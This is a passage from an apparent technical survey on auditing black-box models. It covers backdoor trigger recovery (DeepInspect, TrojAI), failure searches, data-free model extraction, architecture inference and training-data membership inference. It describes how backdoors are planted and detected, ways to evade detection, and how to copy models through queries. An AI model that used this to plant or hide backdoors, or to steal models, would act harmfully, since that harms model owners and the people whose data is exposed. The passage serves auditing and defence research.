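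Casper and colleagues tested the guess by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The target's answer changed from "bee", at 55% confidence, to "fly", at 97%. A hidden pattern of tuned pixels can't explain the change, because no search had tuned the pixels of the traffic light. Some feature of traffic lights other than the circles could still explain it, and pasting in other round, colourful objects would help to narrow down the cause.

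The association also depends on the rest of the picture. The search produced different patches for the same class when it started from photographs of traffic lights instead of bees. A tool that only shows what the target associates with "fly" in general would not reveal this dependence.

A pasted picture does not normally determine the target's answer. Even pasting in photographs of the chosen class itself gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%. But Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures for most of the associations they tested, and displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which pasting had the largest effect. The bee example therefore shows that the failure exists but not how often a traffic light would cause it, and they themselves call the evaluation a proof of concept.

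A person had to look at the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Li and colleagues automated this step in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Their program, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 natural image patches for the 300 that produce activations in the target closest to those of the synthetic patches, then tests them on the target. It found working natural patches for all nine pasting failures that earlier researchers had reported for ImageNet classifiers. It also found new failures. A cat on an envelope made the target predict "carton", and young children on a tandem made it predict "tricycle", presumably because of what tends to appear together in the training photographs.

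SNAFUE also showed that many synthetic failures have no good natural counterpart. One test, relevant to self-driving cars, tried to make the target mistake photographs of clothing for things like fire engines and traffic lights. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches that SNAFUE selected did. An auditor who reported only the synthetic results would have made the target look far more likely to mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle than the natural patches suggest.

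### Recovering a planted trigger

Some failures are deliberate. Someone who controls a model's training can plant a trojan, or backdoor, that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan because their images don't contain the trigger.

From 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on finding trojans in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger, takes more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions.

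*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is an early version of trigger inversion that uses a generator. It starts from the idea that a trojan leaves a shortcut between classes. In a clean digit classifier, a picture of any other digit needs a fairly large change before the model calls it a five. If someone has planted a trigger for "five", adding a small white square is enough. So if the smallest change needed to reach one class is much smaller than the change needed to reach the others, something is probably wrong with the model.

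The auditor may have no training images, so DeepInspect first reconstructs some. It adjusts an input until the target is confident that the input belongs to class $t$, and repeats this for every class. A conditional generator $G(z,t)$ then takes random numbers $z$ and a class $t$ and produces a change to add to a reconstructed image $x$. Its training minimises

$$L_{\text{trigger}}+\gamma_1L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2L_{\text{pert}}.$$

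The first term falls as the target becomes more confident that $x+G(z,t)$ belongs to class $t$. The second is meant to make the altered image hard to tell from the original, and the third penalises changes above a set size. Chen and colleagues choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the changes work at least 95% of the time. They call this a conditional GAN with the target as its discriminator, although the target is not trained.

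In its last step, DeepInspect looks for a class whose change is unusually small. Suppose the changes for ten classes have sizes 12, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 (invented numbers). The median is 51. The five sizes below it are 39, 9, 6, 4 and 1 away from it, and the median of these distances is 6. Multiplying this 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, a unit comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest change is 39/8.9, or about 4.4, units below the median, and the next smallest is about 1 unit below. DeepInspect flags any class more than 2 units below the median, which here is only the class with size 12.

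On five benchmarks covering digits, traffic signs, ImageNet and faces, the infected models scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and every clean model scored below 2. Chen and colleagues also compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse, which recovers a trigger for each class separately. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed three of the trigger sizes, while DeepInspect missed none. However, Neural Cleanse normally uses clean data and had to use reconstructed images here. When both methods had clean data, they did about equally well.

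The test has some weaknesses. In one experiment, a single trigger made the model assign digits at random to several classes. DeepInspect detected the trigger with three or five such classes but not with seven, probably because no class is an outlier when most of the ten have a small trigger. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the test could choose classes for which the trigger would not be unusually small.

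A low score also does not mean that the trigger is gone. After Chen and colleagues repaired their infected ImageNet model, its score fell from 3.82 to 1.67, low enough to pass. The trigger still worked on 9.4% of images, far more often than chance would explain in a model with 1,000 classes.

The cutoff also needs more work. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of a clean model's classes would fall below it, or 23 false alarms for a model with 1,000 classes. These clean models produced none, so the sizes in them can't have been normally distributed, and the paper's 5% significance level for the cutoff is a poor guide to how often a clean model would fail the test.

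DeepInspect uses the target model's gradients both to reconstruct the images and to train the generator. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call it a black-box method and assume that the auditor sees only confidence scores. With only those scores, an auditor would have to estimate the gradients from a very large number of queries.

### How many planted triggers people recognise

Planted triggers can also test the auditor's tools, because the correct answer is known in advance. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark from one ImageNet classifier with 12 planted triggers. Four were patches, such as a smiley face. Four were styles that changed the texture of the whole picture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph. For example, the classifier was trained to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

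They then tried nine tools that construct images to show what drives the target towards a class. One hundred people per tool looked at its ten best pictures for each trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, a list that a real auditor wouldn't have. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it, since $0.42+0.58/8\approx0.49$.

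No tool helped people find the style triggers. The most successful tools included SNAFUE and two methods that search with a GAN generator, one by adjusting its latent values and the other by retraining it. TABOR, a trigger-recovery method developed for small patterns, was among the worst. DeepInspect's perfect score was on a different task. It only has to establish that one class has a suspiciously small trigger, while these tools have to produce a picture that a person can recognise. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools together gave the best result, though the difference was not statistically significant.

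Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for the target's answer. They made the test easy by supplying images that already contained a patch trigger, but most of the methods still struggled to do better than a program that marks edges. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the answer changes, consistently did better.

The classifier also had four secret object triggers, and identifying them became a competition task. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* how many each entry identified.

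| Entry | How it looks for a trigger | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains a GAN generator to draw patches that fool the target | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures the target's sensitivity to concepts given as words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Recovers a rough trigger, captions it and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels directly, with few assumptions about realism | 3 of 4 |
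| SNAFUE | Finds natural images that resemble synthetic patches | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the 12 original triggers. The diffusion-based entry made the most realistic pictures, but realism did not give it an advantage. A wrong caption can also turn a rough pattern into a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

The two entries that found all four triggers, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compared the infected classifier with a clean one, which an outside auditor of a finished product rarely has. TextCAVs, a relative of the concept vectors in the melanoma study, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the infected classifier than the clean one.

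Triggers that work more often aren't necessarily easier to find. The entrants found the secret triggers, which changed the target's answer in only 18% to 40% of cases, but the style triggers, which worked in 82% to 100% of cases, remain hard to find.

Planted triggers may also be easier to find than ordinary faults, because networks tend to learn them very strongly, so doing well on this benchmark is a minimum requirement for a tool. Reese and colleagues found that "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model picks up without any attacker, such as always associating cows with grass, can work much like planted triggers. They also found that moving a detection method from one domain to another took a lot of work. They regard trojans in large language models as unsolved, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Automated questioning, the subject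 of a later section, is the usual way of searching language models for failures.

### From single failures to regions of failure

Most of these searches stop once they have a few good examples, but an auditor who wants to describe a problem needs to know how far it extends.

Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, published in October 2026, try to map the whole region of latent codes on which a target fails. Their method, ATLAS, needs the target's probabilities but no gradients. For an image that should show class $s$, it scores how strongly the target prefers a chosen wrong class $t$:

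$$\text{score}=\log p_t-\max_{i\neq t}\log p_i.$$

The score equals the difference between the two classes' logits. If the target assigns a probability of 60% to the wrong class and 30% to the next best, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A score of zero or more counts as a failure, and the codes where the score is exactly zero form the boundary of the failure region.

ATLAS learns the score from the queries made so far using a Gaussian process, which returns a prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every code. The Gaussian process is a surrogate only in a narrow sense, because it predicts one number and ATLAS uses it to choose the next queries.

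With few queries, these predictions are often badly wrong. ATLAS therefore sets aside some random codes, measures the target's true score on each, and trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. Subtracting the predicted error gives the calibrated score. If the first model predicts 0.4 in an area where the measured scores are around −0.1, the second learns an error of about 0.5 there, and the calibrated score is about −0.1.

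Each round then samples in four small regions. Two are at the boundary, where $\mu$ is close to zero and $\sigma$ is large, and queries there improve the map. The other two are in the interior, where failure is likely, and queries there collect examples of failure. The estimated probability of failure at a code is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this probability is 84%. After each round, ATLAS refits its models and chooses new regions.

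Sampling both the interior and the boundary can give the auditor many examples of failures and a better map of the failure region. On Rastrigin, a 100-dimensional test function, sampling only the interior produced failures in 91% of queries, but the resulting map identified just 0.6% of the failure region. Sampling only the boundary identified 16% of the region, but only 1.5% of queries were failures. Splitting the queries evenly identified 19%, and half of the queries were failures. On another function, Rosenbrock, however, boundary sampling alone identified 63% of the region, compared with 41% for the combination.

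Test functions are useful here because their true failure regions are known. Gibson and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the space counted as failure and allowed 650 queries, 112 of them for calibration. The table shows the results in 100 dimensions. Recall is the share of the true failure region that the map marks as failure, and precision is the share of the marked region that actually fails.

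| Function | Recall, ATLAS | Precision, ATLAS | Recall without calibration | Recall, better of two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 20.8% | 60.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Rastrigin | 18.7% | 52.9% | 0.2% | 14.9% |
| Rosenbrock | 41.0% | 55.0% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Much of ATLAS's improvement comes from calibration, but the map still misses between 59% and 81% of the failures. In ten dimensions, recall was between 51% and 79%. Latent codes for images often contain a hundred numbers or more, and a failure that matters in practice may occupy much less than 5% of the space, so these maps will probably be incomplete.

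Gibson and colleagues then searched the latent spaces of image generators for failures in real classifiers, again with 650 queries. They used about 20 pairs of true and wrong classes for each classifier. These are the averages for an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits:

| Method | Pairs with at least one failure | Queries to first failure | Failures found | Evenness of spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
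| ATLAS | 95% | 164 | 174 | 0.63 |
| NES | 75% | 181 | 226 | 0.58 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60 | 255 | 0.27 |
| BayesOpt | 100% | 36 | Stops at one | Not applicable |
| Random codes | 26% | 408 | 1.2 | 0.92 |

NES, SignHunter and BayesOpt are designed to find a single failure, and SignHunter and BayesOpt do this clearly better than ATLAS. ATLAS's advantage is the set of failures it returns. SignHunter's failures are tightly clustered, while NES's are spaced almost as evenly as ATLAS's but cover a smaller area. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, ATLAS found failures for every pair, compared with 85% of pairs for NES and SignHunter. Nobody knows the true failure region of any of these classifiers, so the figures compare the methods but do not show how much of the region each one covered.

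A set of failures can suggest a cause that one example would not. When the target misclassified stingrays as great white sharks, every image showed open ocean and none showed the features of a shark. The target may have relied on the background, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. But the generator may put most stingrays in open ocean, including those the target classifies correctly. The auditor should compare the failures with correctly classified images from the same generator, and then test the target on real photographs of stingrays with and without open water.

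Some recorded failures may be the generator's mistakes rather than the target's. The auditor treats the class requested from the generator as the image's "true" class. If the generator is asked for a four but draws something closer to a nine, the target's answer of "nine" counts as an error. Searching for high scores will favor such drawings, so someone needs to look at a sample of the failures before reporting their number.

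### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose that an auditor runs one of these searches and finds nothing. The result depends entirely on how they chose the inputs.

The simple case is random sampling. If the target fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the auditor draws $n$ of them independently, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

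$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor sends 3,000 random queries and sees no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on a thousand of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million queries with no failure.

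For small samples, the exact formula is better than the approximation. DeepInspect missed none of the five infected models in its main test. These five were not a random sample of infected models, but even if they had been, the true miss rate could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%.

The rule assumes that the auditor draws the inputs from the population that matters, that the target stays the same, and that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If the inputs come from a generator, the bound applies to the generator's images, not to photographs in general.

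An adversarial search breaks the rule's main assumption because it chooses each input based on earlier answers. It can prove that a failure exists, but it can't measure how frequent failures are. For the digit classifier, an average of 174 of ATLAS's 650 queries for each pair of classes were failures (27%), compared with 1.2 of 650 random codes (about 0.2%). The 27% depends on how the search chose its inputs, so an auditor who reported it as the target's failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about 145.

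The same results show why random sampling isn't enough either. For roughly three quarters of the pairs, 650 random codes produced no failures. By the rule of three, failures make up less than about 0.5% of the sampled latent space for each of those pairs. Yet ATLAS found failures for nearly all the pairs. Both results are correct, since a failure region can be too small to hit by chance but still be found by a deliberate search. The frequency of failures matters mostly to someone worried about accidents, while someone worried about an attacker will care whether any exist.

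When an adversarial search finds nothing, there is no equivalent of $3/n$. The target may have no failures, or the search may have climbed towards the wrong part of the space. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find, and known-answer controls can provide an estimate. Suppose that one model in ten has a trojan, and that the search finds 80% of trojans and never raises a false alarm. After an empty search, the chance that a model has one falls from 10% to

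$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx2.2\%.$$

If the trojan has a style trigger and the search can't find style triggers, the chance stays at 10% however many queries the auditor makes. The 80% is also likely too high if the controls are easier to find than real faults.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by searching first and then counting. If the search suggests that the target model mistakes stingrays for sharks when they are in open ocean, the auditor can test the model on 300 random photographs of stingrays in open ocean. If it makes no errors, its failure rate on such photographs is below about 1%, and if it makes 30, the rate is around 10%.

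### Failures the generator can't draw

Mode collapse limits both approaches, since neither random sampling nor a search can test images that the generator never produces. Suppose 3,000 random images from a generator cause no failures, but 5% of real photographs are of kinds it never produces. The target could fail on all of that 5%. Even if the generator produces everything else in the right proportions, the auditor can claim only that the failure rate on real photographs is below $0.95\times0.1\%+5\%$, or about 5.1%, and more queries would reduce only the first term.

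An auditor can check a generator for mode collapse with a diversity test that Arora, Risteski and Zhang based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, duplicates in a fairly small batch of generated images show that the generator produces only a limited variety of images.

If a generator produces $N$ different images with equal probability, the chance that a batch of $s$ contains no duplicate is about

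$$e^{-s(s-1)/(2N)}.$$

Setting this to one half gives $N\approx s(s-1)/1.39$. The auditor generates a batch, uses a program to find the most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are near-duplicates. They repeat this with new batches, adjusting the batch size $s$ until about half of the batches contain a duplicate. If that happens at 500 images, the generator can effectively produce about 180,000 distinct images. The test needs no access to the target, so an auditor can run it before making any queries.

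The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If a generator produced one particular image 1% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, half of all batches of 168 images would contain duplicates. The estimate would then be about 20,000 distinct images, even though the generator could produce an unlimited number. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that a generator repeats images, but not necessarily that it can produce only a small number of different ones.

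Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a generator could draw an endless variety of zeros, with no duplicates, and never draw a seven. Missing kinds of images are the problem for an audit, and the test doesn't detect them. The auditor therefore also has to compare the generator's images with real ones, for example by counting how many belong to each class.

Even that can miss a gap within a class, such as stingrays in an aquarium. A more direct check uses real photographs that the target is known to get wrong. The auditor finds the latent code that best reproduces each photograph, generates the image and queries the target again. If the target gets the new image right, the generator did not reproduce whatever caused the error, and a search of its latent space would probably have missed that error.

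## Training a copy of the target

Many of the methods described so far need gradients, and all of them use up queries to the target. An auditor with only query access can avoid both limits by training a surrogate on the target's outputs. Unlike the surrogate inside ATLAS, which predicts a single score, this one is in effect a copy of the whole target. Its gradients are easy to compute, and querying it takes only computing time.

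Most research on copying models treats it as theft and calls it model extraction. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits the first formal account to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks through their prediction interfaces.

A copy can learn only from the target's answers, so the choice of queries matters a lot. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with photographs from CIFAR-100, which come from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10's, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. With photographs of house numbers, the best copy reached 66.6%, and with handwritten digits only 37.2%. A classifier that reads house numbers was far easier to copy, and even querying it with random noise gave a copy with over 84% accuracy.

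### A generator trained on disagreement

The auditor of a classifier for a rare disease may have no suitable images at all. Truong and colleagues and, at about the same time, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, used a generator to supply the queries. It trains against the copy:

$$\min_S\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(f(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the target, $S$ the copy, $G$ the generator and $z$ its latent code, and $L$ measures how far apart the two models' answers are. Suppose the target gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and the copy gives it 55%. Training the generator makes it produce more images with wide gaps like this. Training the copy on the target's answers closes the gap, so the generator then has to produce other images on which the two models disagree.

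The copy takes the place of a GAN's discriminator, but there are no real examples, and nothing in the objective makes the images realistic. The generator also has no fixed distribution to learn, because the most useful images change whenever the copy improves. As the images change, the copy can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore trained it on old queries as well as new ones, which raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average without extra queries.

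The choice of $L$ also matters. Kariyappa and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the copy and the target. Its gradient shrinks too, so the generator's training signal weakens as the copy approaches the target. Truong and colleagues instead summed the absolute differences between the two models' logits, and the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.7% to 88.1%. Their target returned only probabilities, but they recovered the logits almost exactly by taking logarithms and subtracting the mean. This worked because the logits of the networks they tested averaged close to zero.

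### Estimating gradients from queries

Training the copy needs only the target's answers. Training the generator is harder, because it requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the image changes, and that depends on the target's gradient. Both teams estimate it by taking small steps in random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

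The image $x$ consists of $d$ numbers, each $u_i$ is a random vector of length 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small step, such as 0.001. If the disagreement rises from 1.500 to 1.502 over one such step, its slope in that direction is 2. The estimate then points along $u_i$, or the opposite way if the disagreement falls. The formula multiplies by $d$ because averaging over random directions shrinks the gradient by a factor of $d$.

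A generator has millions of weights, and estimating a gradient for all of them would take far too many queries. Both teams therefore estimate the gradient only for the image, which has 3,072 numbers in CIFAR-10, and then use ordinary backpropagation to compute the gradient for the generator's weights.

Changing one number at a time would take 3,073 queries per image, while using a single random direction takes two. The resulting estimate is very poor, but Truong and colleagues found it good enough to train a copy to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries. With ten directions, the copy needed 20 million to do the same, because more of the queries went into the estimates and fewer into training. The sign of the estimate still matters, since the copy never got beyond 20% accuracy when they reversed it at random half the time.

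Kariyappa and colleagues also ran their method with the target's exact gradients. This raised accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets but made a negligible difference at 30 million queries, so gradient access adds little to copying when queries are plentiful.

The estimates require probabilities from the target, not just labels. A later method, DisGUIDE, removes this requirement by training two copies and having the generator produce images on which they disagree. If the copies give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the target. The generator's gradients pass only through the copies, so the target only has to supply labels. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) built on this in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* with MetaDFME, which trains the generator so that its images change less from one round to the next.

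### Results from 2020 to 2026

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the adversarial generator with a diffusion model. They prompted it with "a photo of a" and each class name, trained the copy on the resulting images, and only then queried the target about some of them. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Source of queries | Target returns | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
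|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Disagreement with the target | Probabilities | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | Disagreement with the target | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| DisGUIDE, run by Nguyen and colleagues | Disagreement between copies | Labels | 10 million | 95.6% | 81.8% |
| MetaDFME | Disagreement between copies | Labels | 10 million | 95.6% | 85.2% |
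| Shi and colleagues | Pretrained diffusion model | Labels | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% |

The older results have been hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues, who did not have the code for MAZE, got only 45.6% from their own version of it. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Truong's method, it reached 59.1% after 30 million queries. Part of the drop may be because Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's images to the generator's range of pixel values, since an outsider would rarely know that range. Truong and colleagues warn that the results may be sensitive to the settings, and their query counts leave out the queries used for tuning.

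The copy's accuracy can also swing widely during training. In one run of DisGUIDE, it was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An auditor needs real data to tell which version is better, but even a few hundred labelled photographs are enough, so they are worth collecting.

By 2026, researchers were trying to use far fewer queries. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, note that an untrained GAN generator produces noise, so it wastes thousands of queries before its images become informative. Their method instead searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, for images about which the target is unsure. With 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with a house-number classifier 52.1% of the time. They report that this is over 16% better than earlier GAN methods, but a copy that disagrees with the target nearly half the time is of little use in an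 audit. The method also measures uncertainty by the entropy of the target's answer, which is a little puzzling because Thesia and Suthar assume that the target returns only a label, and a label has no entropy.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that data-free methods for copying models have spread beyond vision, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* mentions text classifiers that researchers copied with random queries.

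### Agreement on average and agreement where it matters

The copy that Shi and colleagues trained was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before any queries to the target, because the diffusion model's images were good. It had seen none of the target's answers at that point, so it wasn't yet a copy in any useful sense. According to the paper's table, 5,000 queries added only about one percentage point, although another passage gives an accuracy of 87% for the same number of queries.

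Most of the security papers report accuracy because a thief wants a model that performs the task well. Nguyen and colleagues give this reason explicitly, and contrast the thief with an attacker who is preparing a further attack and needs a copy that also repeats the target's mistakes. An auditor needs the same kind of copy as that attacker. In the last row of the table, the target is wrong on 6.1% of images and the copy on 18.5%. These figures would be the same whether the copy repeated all of the target's errors or none of them.

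Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, is the better measure, but it can still mislead because it is an average. Suppose a target classifies 10,000 skin lesions and wrongly labels 100 melanomas harmless. A copy that labels those 100 melanomas correctly and matches the target on the other 9,900 lesions has 99% fidelity, but an auditor who studied it would find none of the target's failures. Another copy also has 99% fidelity if it repeats all 100 mistakes but differs from the target on 100 harmless lesions.

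A copy can easily miss the target's rare failures, because training reduces the average disagreement between the two models and rare inputs hardly affect that average. A trojan is the extreme case. If none of the queries contains the trigger, the target's answers contain no evidence of the trojan, and a copy trained on them can lack it.

The auditor should therefore measure agreement separately on the inputs that matter, such as those the target is known to get wrong, those from members of small groups, and those close to the decision boundary. A large random sample can contain too few of these inputs to measure agreement well. If one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the population, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten examples. Even if the copy agrees with the target on all ten, it could disagree on up to 26% of such inputs, at 95% confidence.

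### Boundaries and influential features

A faithful copy has nearly the same decision boundaries as its target, and one way to test this is to see whether adversarial examples made for the copy also fool the target. Shi and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 copy trained with 150,000 queries. With the most successful attack, 70.8% of the examples fooled the target, compared with 19.5% when the copy came from Truong's method. An auditor can check each example with one query to the target, so false alarms from the copy are easy to rule out. Failures that the copy doesn't share are a bigger problem, because nothing prompts the auditor to look for them.

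An auditor could also use the copy's gradients to look for influential features. The auditor would train StylEx through the copy, then run its attribute search on the target itself, since the search needs only scores. This could still fail as StylEx did for retinal disease. If the copy ignores a small lesion, its gradients won't train the generator to draw it.

### Reconstructing typical inputs

A copy can also help to show what the target's training data looked like. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, train a surrogate and a generator together for this purpose. In each round, they query the target on 64 images of random noise and 64 from the generator, and train the surrogate on its outputs. They then freeze the surrogate and train the generator to produce images that the surrogate assigns to a chosen class. The gradients pass through the surrogate, so the method does not need to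 estimate the target's gradients.

An attack on one class took 320,000 queries on average, or about six hours at 70 milliseconds a query. At that rate, the 20 million queries in Truong's experiment would take 16 days.

The images GAMIN reconstructs tend towards the average of a class rather than any one training example. Thirteen volunteers who tried to name digits reconstructed from digit classifiers were right 55% of the time for the simplest target, but only about 20% for the deepest convolutional network. Guessing would give 10%. For one target, the surrogates for "1" and "3" had almost the same fidelity, 0.75 and 0.74, yet 15% of the volunteers recognised the 1 and all of them recognised the 3. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that high fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a recognisable reconstruction. However, they measured fidelity on random noise, which is weak evidence of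 how well the surrogate imitates the target on digits.

They also attacked classifiers of skin colour trained on portraits of members of parliament. The reconstructions showed the outlines of faces but no sign of skin colour, even in the middle of the image. The classifiers may have relied on outlines, which would be a serious fault, but the images are too blurry to show whether they did. Changing the skin tone in real portraits and querying the target again would be a better test.

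### Inferring the target's architecture

A copy works best if it is built like the target, but an outsider usually doesn't know the target's architecture. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, showed that an outsider can infer much of it from the target's answers. They assembled 11,282 digit classifiers that differed in 12 respects, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the amount of training data. They then trained another network, called a metamodel, to predict all 12 from a classifier's answers to 100 images.

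The metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on classifiers that were not in its training set, compared with 34.9% for guessing. This rose to 80.1% when Oh and colleagues also optimised the 100 images. It fell to 39.5% with ordinary images and only the top label, because good digit classifiers nearly all give the same label. To get around this, Oh and colleagues designed an image that classifiers tend to label "1" if they have a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, and "0" if they don't. The label from a single query with this image correctly indicated whether a classifier had max-pooling 94.8% of the time.

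They also identified which of five families an ImageNet classifier belonged to, with 90.4% accuracy from 100 queries. Knowing the family made attacks slightly more effective. Adversarial examples made for the predicted family fooled the target 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for examples made for a mixture of families.

A metamodel can only predict attribute values that appear in its training set. When the test classifiers had more layers than any it was trained on, the version with optimised images kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing on the other attributes, but it could not give the right number of layers. A commercial system may have a new design, so an auditor should treat the metamodel's answer as a suggestion for which copy to build.

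### Was this song in the training data?

In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) query a target music generator to test whether a particular track was in its training set. They write a caption for the track with an audio-language model, give the caption to the target, and compare the music it returns with the original. They expect the two to be more alike if the target trained on the track. A small classifier makes the decision after training on other generators whose training data are public, so the auditor needs only query access to the target.

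With the best audio encoding, accuracy averaged 97.7% across three generators. It was highest on Stable Audio Open, at 98.6%, with a false positive rate of 1.9% and a false negative rate of 1.0%. Even at these rates, if one in 100 of the tracks that musicians submitted had been in the training set, only about a third of the positive results would be correct.

A more serious problem is that the tracks known to be in the training sets came from existing music collections, while Liu and colleagues made the comparison tracks with another AI music generator, Jam. The classifier could therefore score well just by recognising AI-generated audio. Some of the results fit this explanation. The best encoder was the one that captures low-level acoustic detail, and for one target, ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how alike the originals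 and the new versions were, the averages differed only slightly, at 7.44 out of 10 for training tracks and 6.94 for the others.

They acknowledge that the classifier may partly depend on how they made the comparison tracks. They also cite an earlier study that used ordinary held-out recordings and did little better than chance on single tracks. That study tested large audio generators, including one of their three targets. The next step is to test their classifier on human recordings that were definitely not in the training set. Until someone does, the 98.6% result is weak evidence that an auditor can identify individual training tracks.

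### Privacy and trade secrets

An auditor who copies a target model uses the same methods as someone stealing it. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that companies spend heavily on the data behind their models, and that a stolen copy can help an attacker fool the original, find out whose records it was trained on, or reconstruct sensitive data. Oh and colleagues add that the architecture and training details may also be valuable intellectual property.

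Reconstruction can also harm people outside the dispute. If each class in a face recogniser is one person, a class average shows that person's face. Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide the influence of any single record, but it did not prevent this kind of attack when Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier. GAMIN could still recover what a whole class has in common, because differential privacy protects only individual records.

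The auditor can reply that any customer could send the same queries, so a leak found this way already exists, and the owner is better off hearing about it from an auditor. Secrecy is also harder to defend when it leaves the people affected no other way to check. Liu and colleagues make this argument for musicians who want to know whether a company used their work without consent.

This justifies querying the target but not keeping the copy, which someone else could steal or misuse. The auditor can confirm the findings on the target, publish them, and delete the copy. A method that reveals less about the target, such as ALeBi's comparisons between groups, is preferable where it answers the question. Gradient access would remove much of the reason for making a copy, but many owners are reluctant to provide it.

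Owners may also defend against copying in ways that distort an audit. Thesia and Suthar propose a detector for query sequences that drift steadily in one direction, and report that it cuts the success rate of their own attack to 21.6%. Nguyen and colleagues describe MisGUIDE, a defence that gives deliberately misleading answers to suspicious queries. A copy trained on those answers would misrepresent the target, so an auditor working with the owner's permission should ask whether such a defence is running and have it switched off for the audit.

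## Discriminators that detect a change in a deployed model

Every finding described so far, including one made on a copy, applies to the target as it was when the auditor queried it. Companies keep fine-tuning deployed models, compressing them to save money or moving them to other hardware, often without telling users. Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's message) reached users of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

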